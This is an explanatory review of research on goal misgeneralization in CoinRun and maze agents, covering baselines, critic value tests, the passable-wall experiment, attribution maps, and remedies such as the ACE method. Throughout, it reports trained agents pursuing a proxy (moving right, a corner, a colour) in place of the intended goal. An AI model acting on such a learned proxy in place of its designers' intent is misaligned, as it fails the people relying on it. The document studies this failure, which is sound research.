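A default-trained agent leaves behind many coins that it could easily have taken, which fits several accounts of what it learned. Coins might attract it a little, but too weakly to make it change course. It might be heading for the wall that stood beside every coin in training. Or it might move right wherever it is, with no destination. All these agents would behave almost identically on ordinary levels. To tell them apart, researchers counted the coins that agents collect by accident, changed the levels again, and examined the networks.

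### How many coins does an agent take by accident?

Agents hit many coins by accident, so whether a score shows any attraction to the coin depends on what one compares it with. Three teams chose different comparisons.

The default-trained agents of Langosco and colleagues failed somewhat less often than the team estimated for a policy that cannot see the coin, but this could be because deaths are treated differently in the two figures.

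DeepMind's test avoids this problem because Shah and colleagues compared the same agents with the coin visible and invisible. The agents' skill at staying alive was the same in both conditions, so only the sight of the coin could have affected the reward, and making it invisible hardly changed the reward. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, although these agents had a memory and were trained by a different method from the original ones.

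The company Aligned AI published the most precise numbers, in *CoinRun*. It trained an agent with the original recipe, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin on 59.13% of them. The company compared it with a policy that ignores the picture and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. This policy collected the coin on 55.50%.

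The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points if both policies played 50,000 levels. The trained agent does collect more coins than the random one, but training also taught it other things. *CoinRun* suggests that the whole gap may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, since an agent that lives longer passes more coins.

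A rough calculation supports this and suggests that the gap is surprisingly small. OpenAI's blind policy finished about half of all ordinary levels. Suppose the random policy also survives to the end of half the levels, the danger is the same all along each level, and coins are equally likely to lie anywhere. The random policy would then get as far as the coin on about 72% of levels, and it would have to touch about 77% of those coins to collect 55.5% overall. A trained agent that touched coins at the same rate but almost never died would score about 77%, not 59%.

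So of the coins they got as far as, the trained agent touched a smaller share than the random policy did, unless the trained agent failed to get that far on nearly a quarter of levels. This may be because jumping at random covers more of the space above the ground. The calculation uses a death rate from a different policy on different levels, so it isn't conclusive. But it shows that a score above the random baseline isn't in itself evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin.

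The recordings also suggest that the agent was trying to move right rather than get the coin. In one, it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is still visible behind it. In another, it holds back from some monsters near a coin. It could have jumped straight to the coin and finished the level before the monsters mattered, but to continue right it had to find a way past them.

An agent's failure to turn back for a coin behind it is weaker evidence that it never learned to pursue coins than it may seem. *Understanding RL Vision* notes that on ordinary levels coins never appear in the left half of the picture, because the character is always in the center and the coin is always to its right. An agent could therefore have learned to go for coins ahead of it without learning to turn around for one. Coins that it passes on the way to the wall are a fairer test, and the comparison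 between visible and invisible coins includes those.

The published rates from these studies shouldn't be combined. According to a footnote in *CoinRun*, its score is quite different from the one in the original paper's graph, and one of the original authors confirmed that they had used another baseline and considered Aligned AI's scoring reasonable.

### What raised the critic's estimate?

The agent's behavior alone doesn't establish whether the network assigns value to the coin internally but fails to act on it. The critic is the natural part to examine because it estimates future reward. On an ordinary level, the reward is close when a coin is in view, so a critic that had learned to rely on the coin should raise its estimate wherever one appears.

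Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged its value estimates for each group. The average was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. Having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

The critic had never trained on a level with a moved coin, so it had no way to learn that the actor would miss one. This counts against the explanation that its estimate didn't rise for a coin halfway along the level because the critic is only meant to predict this particular actor's reward, and the actor often runs past coins. The critic's estimates at the end of the level also count against that explanation. They stayed high when there was no coin at the wall, although the agent was about to spend the rest of the episode earning nothing and an accurate estimate would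 have been close to zero.

The result is an average, so it could obscure a small effect, or one that raises the estimate in some scenes and lowers it in others. In the team's earlier work, jbkjr and Langosco followed the critic's estimate through a single episode with a moved coin and thought it "plausible though not certain" that the estimate reacted to the coin. The estimate reacted far more strongly when the right-hand wall was about to come within reach. adamShimi asked in a comment whether they had tried more than one episode. The 950 images are a larger sample, and any reaction to the coin was too small or inconsistent to show up in the average.

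### A wall that the agent could walk through

Running right and heading for the wall are still hard to tell apart, because running right leads to the wall. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than just moving right. To test this, they changed the game so that the character could pass through the wall at the end of the level.

An agent that was trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, or come back after overshooting. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If the episodes were independent, the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%.

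The critic's estimate, by contrast, peaked at around step 35 in a typical episode, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally have been. If the critic had tracked progress to the right, its estimate should have kept rising on the far side of the wall. The team therefore concluded that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall. They called the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because moving right is only a stand-in for reaching the wall, which is itself a stand-in for getting the coin.

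The actor could learn to move right while the critic learned to value reaching the wall, even though both are outputs of one network and share its convolutional layers. The critic influences the actor only during training, and on the training levels every step to the right brought the agent closer to the wall, so moving right led to states the critic valued more highly. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so the actor had no chance to learn that it could go too far.

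Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could pursue the wrong objective even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

The evidence about the critic is more straightforward than the evidence about the actor. In training, touching the coin ended the episode, so the actor never stood at the end wall for any length of time and had no opportunity to learn to stop there. An actor that used the sight of the wall to steer during its approach, but had not learned what to do on arrival, might keep pressing right and pass through, just like one that had only learned to move right. The test therefore rules out an agent that stays at the wall or returns to it, but not one that uses the wall in some way during its approach. An experimenter could check for that by putting a second tall wall elsewhere in the level, or by removing the end wall from the agent's visual input before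 the agent gets near it.

"Move right" still better describes what the actor did. It explains the behavior on both sides of the wall, and why the character keeps pushing against a solid wall for hundreds of steps when there is no coin beside it.

### Attribution maps and what they leave unclear

The value comparison shows that the end of the level raises the critic's estimate, but not which part of the image is responsible. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. They took the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to every pixel, which measures how much the estimate would change if the pixel's color changed very slightly. They then blurred the results so that whole objects stood out instead of isolated dots.

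In the maps, the end wall lit up strongly on both training and test levels, and coins, enemies and saws did so occasionally. The wall was at least as prominent as the coin. From the maps alone, the team concluded only that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

The signs of the gradients are hard to interpret. A saw should presumably make success look less likely, but saws sometimes had positive gradients, so the team ignored the signs and looked only at the size of the influence. A bright patch on these maps therefore shows that an object affects the critic's estimate, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

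Gradients also measure the effect of tiny changes to an image, not of adding or removing an object. If a part of the network that detects coins is already responding as strongly as it can, slightly changing the coin's color will make no difference, though deleting the coin might make a large one. Comparing images with and without coins comes much closer to showing what the agent learned, so it deserves more weight than the maps.

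A map of the critic's estimate is also little help in understanding the actor. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computed gradient maps for both the actor and the critic in two network designs, IMPALA and a variant called Impoola. In both designs, the critic's maps covered large parts of the scene, as expected, since its estimate sums up the whole situation. As the images grew from 64 to 112 pixels on each side, the actor's maps for Impoola became more concentrated on the character, nearby enemies and projectiles. The actor's maps for IMPALA remained diffuse at the higher resolutions. The original CoinRun agents used a version of IMPALA with 64-pixel images, so a map of what their actors relied on might well have been hard to read too.

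### The coin detector in OpenAI's agent

This seems to conflict with *Understanding RL Vision*, which reported in 2020 that OpenAI's CoinRun agent detected coins and treated them as a good sign. The same agent later ran past coins that had been moved. How OpenAI's researchers reached their result helps explain why both findings can be true.

They worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found the clearest responses to objects. Instead of taking one gradient at the actual image, they used a method called integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of turning the layer's activity on gradually. If a is the layer's activity and F is the critic's estimate as a function of that activity, the attribution is

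a × (average gradient of F at αa, for α from 0 to 1)

They approximated the average using ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. Apart from the error in this approximation, the attributions add up to the difference between the critic's estimate and what it would be if the layer were completely inactive. Averaging largely avoids the problem with detectors that are already responding at full strength, because it includes stages at which they respond less strongly.

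The layer has 32 channels, each of which responds to a particular visual feature wherever it appears in the picture. To make the results readable, the researchers reduced these channels to a smaller number of recurring patterns using non-negative matrix factorization, a standard compression technique. They labeled each pattern by looking at the scenes that activated it most strongly. One pattern responded to coins, and others to saws, enemies, and short or long left-facing walls. The attribution for coins was usually positive.

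Hilton and colleagues warned about interpreting such numbers. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network gets no information about which of them should raise the estimate. In their example, the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Either way, the estimate would be about the same on every ordinary level.

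By the same logic, the network could add nothing for the coin and 2% for the wall. Only a level that separates the coin from the wall can show how much a network has learned to add for each, and OpenAI's researchers had no reason to build one. Comparing images with and without coins suggests that the agents Langosco and colleagues trained added close to nothing for the coin.

OpenAI's agent may have been somewhat different, since an object that looked like a coin apparently raised its estimate of success. In one episode, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. But the shape was next to a wall, so a coin in the middle of a level might not have had the same effect. The change was also small and could easily disappear in an average over many different scenes.

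Hilton and colleagues used a stronger method to test whether the patterns for hazards mattered. They edited the network's weights so that the next layer no longer received the saw pattern, and left everything else unchanged. The share of levels that the agent failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they made saws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed because of them on 32.20% of levels. The edited network must therefore still have had other ways to detect saws.

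They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins. Removing the coin pattern and running the agent on ordinary levels would show directly whether the actor needs it. If the actor only moves right, it should finish about as many levels as before.

### Did the coin detector depend on where the coin was?

jbkjr and Langosco applied OpenAI's tools to levels with moved coins to find out why an agent with a coin detector would ignore the coin. They wanted to know whether the critic still valued the coin while the actor ignored it, or whether both ignored it. In the new positions, the coin generally no longer received any positive attribution.

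The team also repeated the search for patterns using scenes from the modified levels. Coins had dominated a single pattern on ordinary levels, but now they appeared in several, some combining coins with saws and others combining coins with colored ground. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive". The network seemed to be sensitive to coins, but how it responded seemed to depend on what was around them.

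If that is right, the original coin detector may have looked clean only because coins had always appeared in the same surroundings. This is plausible given other remarks in *Understanding RL Vision*, which suggests that CoinRun requires little visual ability and that a network can play it by picking out small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work well on images like those the network trained on but behave unpredictably on others. A network that only ever sees coins near a wall can use a shortcut that fails when the coin is above a saw.

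Jacob Hilton, the lead author of the OpenAI study, agreed with the team about the agent's behavior but raised several problems with this analysis in the comments on jbkjr and Langosco's post. One was that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the analysis used the Procgen version, which lacks the squares that show the character's speed. OpenAI had published weights for both versions, so the team could have repeated the analysis with a matching network.

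The mismatch matters more here than for the agent's behavior. In OpenAI's network, the pattern that responds to coins also responds strongly to the speed square when the character is moving right at full speed. Removing the squares therefore changes the activity of the pattern the team was trying to follow, even if no coin has moved.

Hilton also questioned the team's use of the moved-coin levels both to select the most important patterns and to measure how much each one contributed to the critic's estimate. The coin pattern might still contribute something on those levels, but too little to be selected. Hilton suggested selecting the patterns on ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions on the moved-coin levels. An experimenter could then see how the contribution of the same coin detector changes when the coin moves.

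Even a clear drop in the coin's attribution could have two explanations. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, which would mean that the agent partly fails to recognize it. Or they might respond as before while the later layers make less use of the signal, which would mean that the agent recognizes the coin but this doesn't affect what it does. Hilton thought that both probably happened, and that it would be worth checking.

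Hilton's last warning was that the labels could mislead, because researchers name a pattern after the scenes that activate it most, which are extreme cases by design. A pattern that depends only slightly on coins may still have coins in nearly all of its top scenes. One of OpenAI's patterns had saws in every example, but often responded to platforms with no saw nearby. The several patterns that seemed to involve coins on the modified levels may therefore have had little to do with them, and so may the single coin pattern on the ordinary levels.

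These objections leave the explanation for the lost coin signal uncertain, but they do not affect the main findings about Langosco and colleagues' agents. The comparison of 950 images does not require anyone to choose patterns or assign labels, and the passable wall experiment uses only the agent's movements and the critic's output.

### Later studies of CoinRun agents

The most informative later evidence about the network's internals came from a study of agents asking for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) paired an agent trained on the default levels with an expert trained on levels where the coin had been moved. At each step, a rule decided whether the agent should act on its own or ask the expert for an action. The team wanted the agent to ask as soon as it encountered a coin in an unusual place.

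Several of the rules made the agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain, for example when its probabilities were spread over many actions. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. The researchers suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin to be found. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended there, so the agent had hardly any experience of being at the wall. Its confidence near a misplaced coin is more revealing, because no training level had a coin halfway along, yet seeing one hardly changed how sure the agent was about its next move.

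The researchers then looked for signs of the coin in the network's second-to-last layer. They trained an anomaly detector on this layer's activity during ordinary levels so that it could flag unusual activity on the modified ones. They found no correlation between a coin appearing in the middle of the level and the detector's requests for help.

Finally, they trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins to decide when to call the expert. One received the image, and it called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features from that late layer. If anything, it called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%).

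The second helper had apparently found a different clue. It tended to call the expert near ledges. A sizable share of the moved coins lay on ledges, so this is a good strategy for a helper that can't tell where the coin is. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

This is stronger evidence than an attribution map, because the helper would have earned more by using information about the coin if that information had been easy to find in the features. But the helper learned by trial and error, so it might have missed a faint coin signal once asking near ledges worked well. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the same features whether a coin is on the screen. If it did no better than chance, that would be much stronger evidence that the features lack this information.

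Finding a coin detector in a middle layer is compatible with finding none in a late layer. A network can pick out a yellow disk early and lose that information before choosing an action, because on ordinary levels the coin added little to what the actor could get from the rest of the scene. But the two findings come from different networks and different versions of the game, so nobody has yet followed a coin signal through one agent from the first layer to the last.

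More recently, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied several visualization methods to five kinds of agents on CoinRun, including a PPO agent, a Transformer-based one, and some that generate their own rewards for exploring. But each agent encountered only 10 levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on 100 levels, two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the patterns found in them interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for networks trained on 100,000. Agents can largely memorize 10 levels, so studying their internals reveals little about agents that learned to handle new ones.

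*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) experimented on one of the maze agents from the original study by changing the network's internal activity while it played. Adding a "top-right vector" to that activity often seemed to draw the agent toward the top right-hand corner. In one maze, the unmodified agent settled toward the bottom right, but with the vector it went all the way to the top corner. A similar experiment on CoinRun would be to find the activity that makes the agent run right, then remove or reverse it and see whether the character stops, turns around, or goes for the coin.

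## Why did training favor moving right over getting the coin?

Training rewarded the agents only for touching the coin, but they learned something closer to "move right" than to "get the coin." The reward cannot explain this, because getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earn the same reward on every ordinary level. If OpenAI had rewarded the character for reaching the end instead, PPO would have received the same rewards for the same actions and produced the same network, and everyone would have considered its behavior on moved-coin levels correct.

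### Underspecification

Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. Several solutions fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one a training run will find. That depends on the training method's inductive biases, which are whatever leads it to one solution over another when both fit. These biases can come from the network's design, its random starting weights, the images it receives, or the order in which it learns things. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in CoinRun if the biases don't match what the designers intended.

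They compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward behind an agent's behavior. If two rewards would lead to the same behavior in every situation observed so far, an observer cannot tell which one the agent is pursuing.

The team says goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations, because an agent that has only memorized sequences of buttons will fail there. Second, a proxy must be correlated with the reward during training but not later. CoinRun meets both conditions because the agent trains on 100,000 levels and the coin is always at the end wall until the test.

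These conditions make the failure possible but don't guarantee it. Training on the same levels, with the same proxy available, could have produced an agent that sought the coin and passed the test. The conditions are also easy to meet, since almost every real-world problem calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Most of the explanation therefore has to come from inductive biases.

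According to the version of the paper that Langosco and Sharkey presented in 2021, an agent is more likely to learn a proxy if it is simpler than the reward, available often when the reward is rare, or easy to predict when the reward is hard to predict. The last hardly fits CoinRun, where the reward arrives exactly when the character touches a yellow disk. The other two fit better, and the game's camera may also be part of the explanation.

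### Is moving right simpler?

jbkjr and Langosco suggest that training favored running to the end because this policy is "simple in terms of its action space". The agent only has to keep moving as far right as it can. Even a blind policy finishes about half of all ordinary levels, and a network could match it without processing the picture at all, just by making the rightward buttons more likely everywhere. Training can presumably find this improvement very early. The failures that remain come from saws, enemies and chasms, so they teach the agent to watch for hazards, not for coins.

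An agent that learns to move right still has to recognize hazards and time its jumps. A coin-seeking agent would need those skills and more, but the additional skills would earn no extra reward on ordinary levels.

Simple actions are probably not the whole explanation, because the maze agents kept going to the corner where the cheese used to be. adamShimi pointed out that navigating to a corner seems significantly more complex than always moving right. The agent has to find its way around walls, sometimes by moving left or down, and the buttons it needs differ from maze to maze. In both cases, the agents relied on a position when they could have relied on an object. jbkjr and Langosco describe both failures this way, but their description does not explain why training favored the position.

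Whatever the bias toward moving right is, it can't be very strong, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels overcame much of it. It mainly affects which behavior the agent learns when both work equally well in training, rather than preventing the agent from learning about coins.

### Progress is constant, but the coin comes once

The coin gives a reward only once, at the end of a level, while the character can move right at nearly every step. Langosco and Sharkey illustrate the idea with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people mostly pursue things like food, friendship and love, which come up far more often and used to go along with having descendants.

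The comparison is loose because the CoinRun agents received no reward for progress. Progress could affect training only through the critic. *Understanding RL Vision* gives the settings for OpenAI's agent, which show how this might work. When the algorithm evaluated an action, it also counted later differences between outcomes and the critic's estimates, but multiplied their weight by 0.999 × 0.95 for each step of delay. A difference 13 steps later counted about half as much as an immediate one, and a difference 50 steps later about 7% as much.

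The coin's reward therefore had little direct influence on actions early in a level. The agent had to learn those actions mainly from changes in the critic's estimate, which rose as the character cleared hazards and got closer to the end. Once the critic reliably predicted success near the end wall, the agent learned almost nothing more from touching the coin, because the reward matched the prediction.

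This could explain why agents learn to move right early and thoroughly. It explains less well why they ignore a coin in plain view, since a network could learn both to move right and to get the coin.

The best direct evidence for this explanation comes from the game with keys and chests, but it is weak. The agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in their inventory at the top of the screen.

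Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to value keys because picking up a key is more common than opening a chest. But an agent in training could open only as many chests as it had keys, so if it used every key, the two events were equally common. The number of keys also limited its reward, which is reason enough for it to value them.

### The coin is usually out of view

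Another possible explanation is that the agent plays most of a long level without seeing the coin, because Procgen centers the picture on the character. This is the default setting, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running many copies of a game at once. The explanation is an inference from the game's design that nobody has tested.

If a level takes 150 steps to cross and the coin comes into view 25 steps before the character reaches it, any successful agent has to move right for the first 125 steps without seeing a coin. When the coin appears, the agent only has to keep going. In ordinary levels, the agent never needs to change course because of a coin.

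However, the camera's limited view can't be enough to cause this kind of failure. *coinrun videos* shows DeepMind's agents going for coins anywhere in the level after training with coins in the rightmost 20%. A limited view doesn't seem to be necessary either, because the maze agents received a picture of the whole maze and still went to the corner. It may still have made moving right easier to learn in CoinRun, because the agent had no other cue to follow for most of each level.

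### Simple goals or early goals?

A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, summarizes a discussion between Julian and Stefan, two participants at a summer school on AI alignment, about whether training selects simple goals by default. They suspect that it does, and argue that a simpler goal takes fewer of a network's parameters to specify and leaves the others free to vary.

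They illustrate this with a network with only three parameters, so every possible network is a point in three-dimensional space. The networks that pursue a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one parameter, and a line if it fixes two. Training that starts from a random point should be more likely to end up on the surface than on the line. In a real network with millions of parameters, the difference could be enormous. If each parameter a goal fixes had to be in a particular 1% of its range, every additional one would make the share of possible networks that pursue the goal 100 times smaller.

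For CoinRun, the post compares the goals "go to end of the level" and "pick up coin and go to end of level". The second is more complex than it needs to be, because an agent that gets the coin has no reason to go on to the end. A fairer version is "move right until a coin appears, then go to it", which is still longer than "go to end of the level".

A reply to the post suggests considering the order in which a network learns things, rather than how many networks would pursue each goal ("kinetics rather than energetics"). One of the post's examples fits this idea. A DeepMind agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it chopped trees no matter how few were left, and it later learned to chop only when more than six remained. It gave up the simpler habit because that habit was reducing its reward. In CoinRun, running right doesn't reduce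 reward on ordinary levels, so training doesn't push the agent to replace that habit.

Julian and Stefan proposed training a few hundred copies of a network to see which solutions they reach, or setting random parts of a trained network to random values to see how easily its behavior breaks. They had no time to run either experiment.

No published CoinRun experiment appears to separate these explanations, and Langosco and colleagues left for future work the question of which proxies agents tend to learn. One easy test would be to train agents only on levels short enough for the coin to be visible from the first step. If those agents went for moved coins, the camera would be a likely cause. Another easy test, for the role of frequent progress, would be to change the 0.95 in the advantage calculation to 1, so that the coin's reward counts almost fully for every action in the level.

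Results from turning off the centered camera would be harder to interpret. Fitting a long level into a picture 64 pixels wide might shrink the coin to a pixel or so, so an agent that ignored the coin might be unable to see it. This problem had already affected one of the original maze experiments.

### A thousand agents choosing between color and shape

In that experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably chose the gem, apparently because they had learned the goal's color and not its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture for the agent had made the line invisible in about half of a sample of 100 levels, and the gem in only about 20%. The agents' preference for the gem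 was therefore weaker evidence that they had learned color instead of shape.

The researchers rebuilt the test with small mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colors. This cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. In the basic setup, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, giving each agent a different random seed and different training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes. The trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement.

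Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the seed, and most remained skillful.

Much of the agents' apparent preference for color or shape was an arbitrary choice of color channel. Computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. If it relies on the green channel, a green line is a good match for its goal. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. The strength of an agent's preference between those two lines explained 56% of the variation in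 its choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and some behaved unlike any of the others. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The channel explanation also did not fit every result. The researchers expected no misgeneralization from agents trained on a red line against black, which is visible in only one channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

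CoinRun looks different, because agents trained with different seeds consistently ran past the coin. If the choice between the coin and the right-hand end were as arbitrary as the choice between red and green, some agents should have gone for the coin. This suggests that something about the game or the training method favors moving right, as all three explanations above imply. But DeepMind trained only 10 agents on ordinary levels. Even if none of them sought the coin, training could still produce a coin-seeking agent on as many as a quarter of all seeds.

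### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (May 2026) studied how agents choose between equivalent goals. They first trained 12 agents in mazes to each reach a single colored shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced another 96 agents. They tested all 108 agents on every pair of 24 objects (276 pairs), with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that the agents had never seen.

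The agents chose between objects with surprising consistency, although training had never required it. The researchers used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Shape generally mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to favor that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

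Brown and Young reproduced these patterns with a simple model. An object's value v is the value of its color plus the value of its shape, and the agent reaches it with probability

e^v / (1 + e^v)

when no other object is present. Training raises the value of the goal in steps proportional to 1 − τv, where τ is a constant that the researchers fitted at 0.698. Learning therefore stops when v reaches 1/τ, or about 1.43, no matter which feature supplied the value. Each feature's share of the increase depends on how strongly the network responds to it.

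In the published results, when an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross, about two-thirds of the value goes to the cross shape and one-third to red. The cross shape ends up with a value of about 0.97. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red already has a value of about 0.80 when the red cross appears. That leaves less value to learn, so the cross shape reaches only about 0.36.

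Something similar may have happened in CoinRun. If the agent already earns nearly all the available reward by running right and dodging hazards, little reward is left to teach it to value the coin. This supports the suggestion that the order of learning matters. Learning to run right first would keep the agent from learning to seek the coin, even if a coin-seeking network were not much more complex.

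The study is less clear about how much order matters. A version of the model that ignored the order of the two training stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, with an average error of 0.1534 compared with 0.1513. A version that ignored the first stage had a much larger error, 0.2041. The agents' earlier training affected their preferences, but most of the effect did not depend on which object came first.

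Brown and Young also placed their objects at random, so an agent never had to choose between an object and a direction, as it does in CoinRun. They used one network design and a single seed for each agent, so their data can't show how often an agent would have turned out differently by chance.

Brown and Young found that shape outweighs color, the reverse of what the original maze experiment suggested. The size of the objects may explain the difference. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square, whereas the objects in the largest original mazes took up one to four pixels when they were visible at all. An agent can't learn much about the shape of something that small. What an agent learns to pursue thus seems to depend partly on how the game presents the alternatives, so the effect of the camera in CoinRun is worth testing.

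Doing this with as many agents as Ramanauskas and Şimşek used would take a lot of computing time. At about 30 GPU hours per agent, training 500 agents with the original CoinRun recipe would take 15,000 GPU hours, or about 20 months on a single GPU.

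## Can the failure be prevented without rewarding the agent on moved coins?

Placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels removes much of the failure, but the agent then earns reward for collecting moved coins. A designer can't always do this, because they may not have thought of moving the coin, or they may only be able to measure the reward on the original training levels.

The training levels alone can't determine which objective the agent should follow. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then encounters one with a vase on it. The robot's training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. A remedy therefore has to add information from elsewhere, and those that researchers have tried differ mainly in what they add.

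### One question to a person: the ACE method

Stuart Armstrong, a cofounder of Aligned AI, offered readers of an AI safety forum $50 for the first relevant reference on this problem and $100 for the best one. He wanted a neural network that would produce both candidate rewards, "get the coin" and "go right", from the game data alone. He excluded two easier approaches, both of which give the method part of the answer in advance. One starts with a list of possible rewards and discards those that don't fit. The other describes the game in terms a person has chosen, such as "the coin" and "the right-hand side".

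Aligned AI later published its own solution for *CoinRun*, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trains on ordinary levels with the usual reward, which provides examples of situations that did and did not earn a reward. Each example combines two successive pictures, which show the character's motion, with a bar whose shade of gray indicates the action.

The agent then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 steps of each, about 2,500 steps in total, with no reward information. ACE compares these pictures with the earlier examples and produces two hypotheses about the reward, which in this experiment corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

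Aligned AI has not published how ACE finds the two hypotheses, except to call it a "proprietary algorithm" that relies on diversification. It may work like published diversification methods such as DivDis, which trains a network with several outputs that must all fit the labeled examples, and penalizes them if their predictions on unlabeled data are too closely related. In CoinRun, two outputs would both have to predict a reward for a coin beside the end wall. To avoid the penalty on unlabeled pictures, one might respond to a coin without a wall and the other to a wall without a coin.

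To choose between the hypotheses, the method shows a person two pictures, one that scores highly under each hypothesis. The person picks one, which supplies one bit of information. The agent then trains for 100,000 timesteps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis in place of the real reward. A "prudent" version doesn't ask anyone and instead maximizes the average reward under the two hypotheses.

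On 50,000 new levels with moved coins, the agent that had the person's answer collected the coin 71.70% of the time, and the prudent version collected it 65.42% of the time. The default-trained agent collected it 59.13% of the time, and a policy that moves right at random did so 55.50% of the time. The recordings suggest that the extra coins were not just accidents. In one short level, both agents jump over the coin, but the default-trained agent then stays at the wall while the ACE agent turns around and collects it.

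The prudent version improved on the default-trained agent by only half as much, possibly because its two objectives conflict. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that takes a coin halfway along gives up the reward for reaching the end. To earn both rewards, it would have to run to the end first and then come back, often for a coin it can no longer see.

### Did ACE solve the problem?

The ACE agent still missed the coin on 28.3% of levels, although Aligned AI presented the method as a solution to the CoinRun problem. Plaut reports that a trained agent collects the coin on roughly 95% of ordinary levels. If a good coin-seeking agent could do as well with moved coins, ACE closed about 35% of the gap between the default-trained agent's rate and 95%. The company based its "more than four-fold improvement" on how far each agent exceeded the random policy (16.20 points against 3.63).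 The ACE agent collected the coin 21% more often than the default-trained agent.

The agent might have missed coins because the chosen hypothesis assigns high values to some things other than the coin, or because the agent had too little practice. Its additional training lasted 100,000 timesteps, which is 1/2,000 of the original training, or about 670 levels at 150 steps each. An experimenter could distinguish these causes by training another copy of the agent with the real reward for the same number of timesteps. If that copy also collected about 72% of the coins, the hypothesis would be as useful as the real reward, and too little practice would be the more likely cause.

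Outsiders can't easily run this comparison while the algorithm is secret. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough* that a patent was pending. The published results also give just one percentage for each kind of agent, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

ACE gets no reward from the game on moved-coin levels, but the person's answer still gives it information about the reward. Only the prudent version works without that answer. Both versions need access to moved-coin levels, first to collect pictures and then to practice. The original test was harder in this respect, because the default-trained agents encountered moved coins without preparation.

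Kahn describes ACE as testing which hypothesis better accounts for the new data. Unrewarded pictures fit both hypotheses, so they can't be used to tell which is better, and in the published experiment a person chose between them. Armstrong told Kahn that the method was already making good progress with half as many examples, and that the company was aiming for a system that finds the right objective the first time it meets unfamiliar data. A self-driving car needs this ability because it can't observe 50 people crossing the road outside a crosswalk before it has to respond correctly to one. Kahn notes that an Uber car would have needed the ability in 2018, when it killed a woman who was crossing this way.

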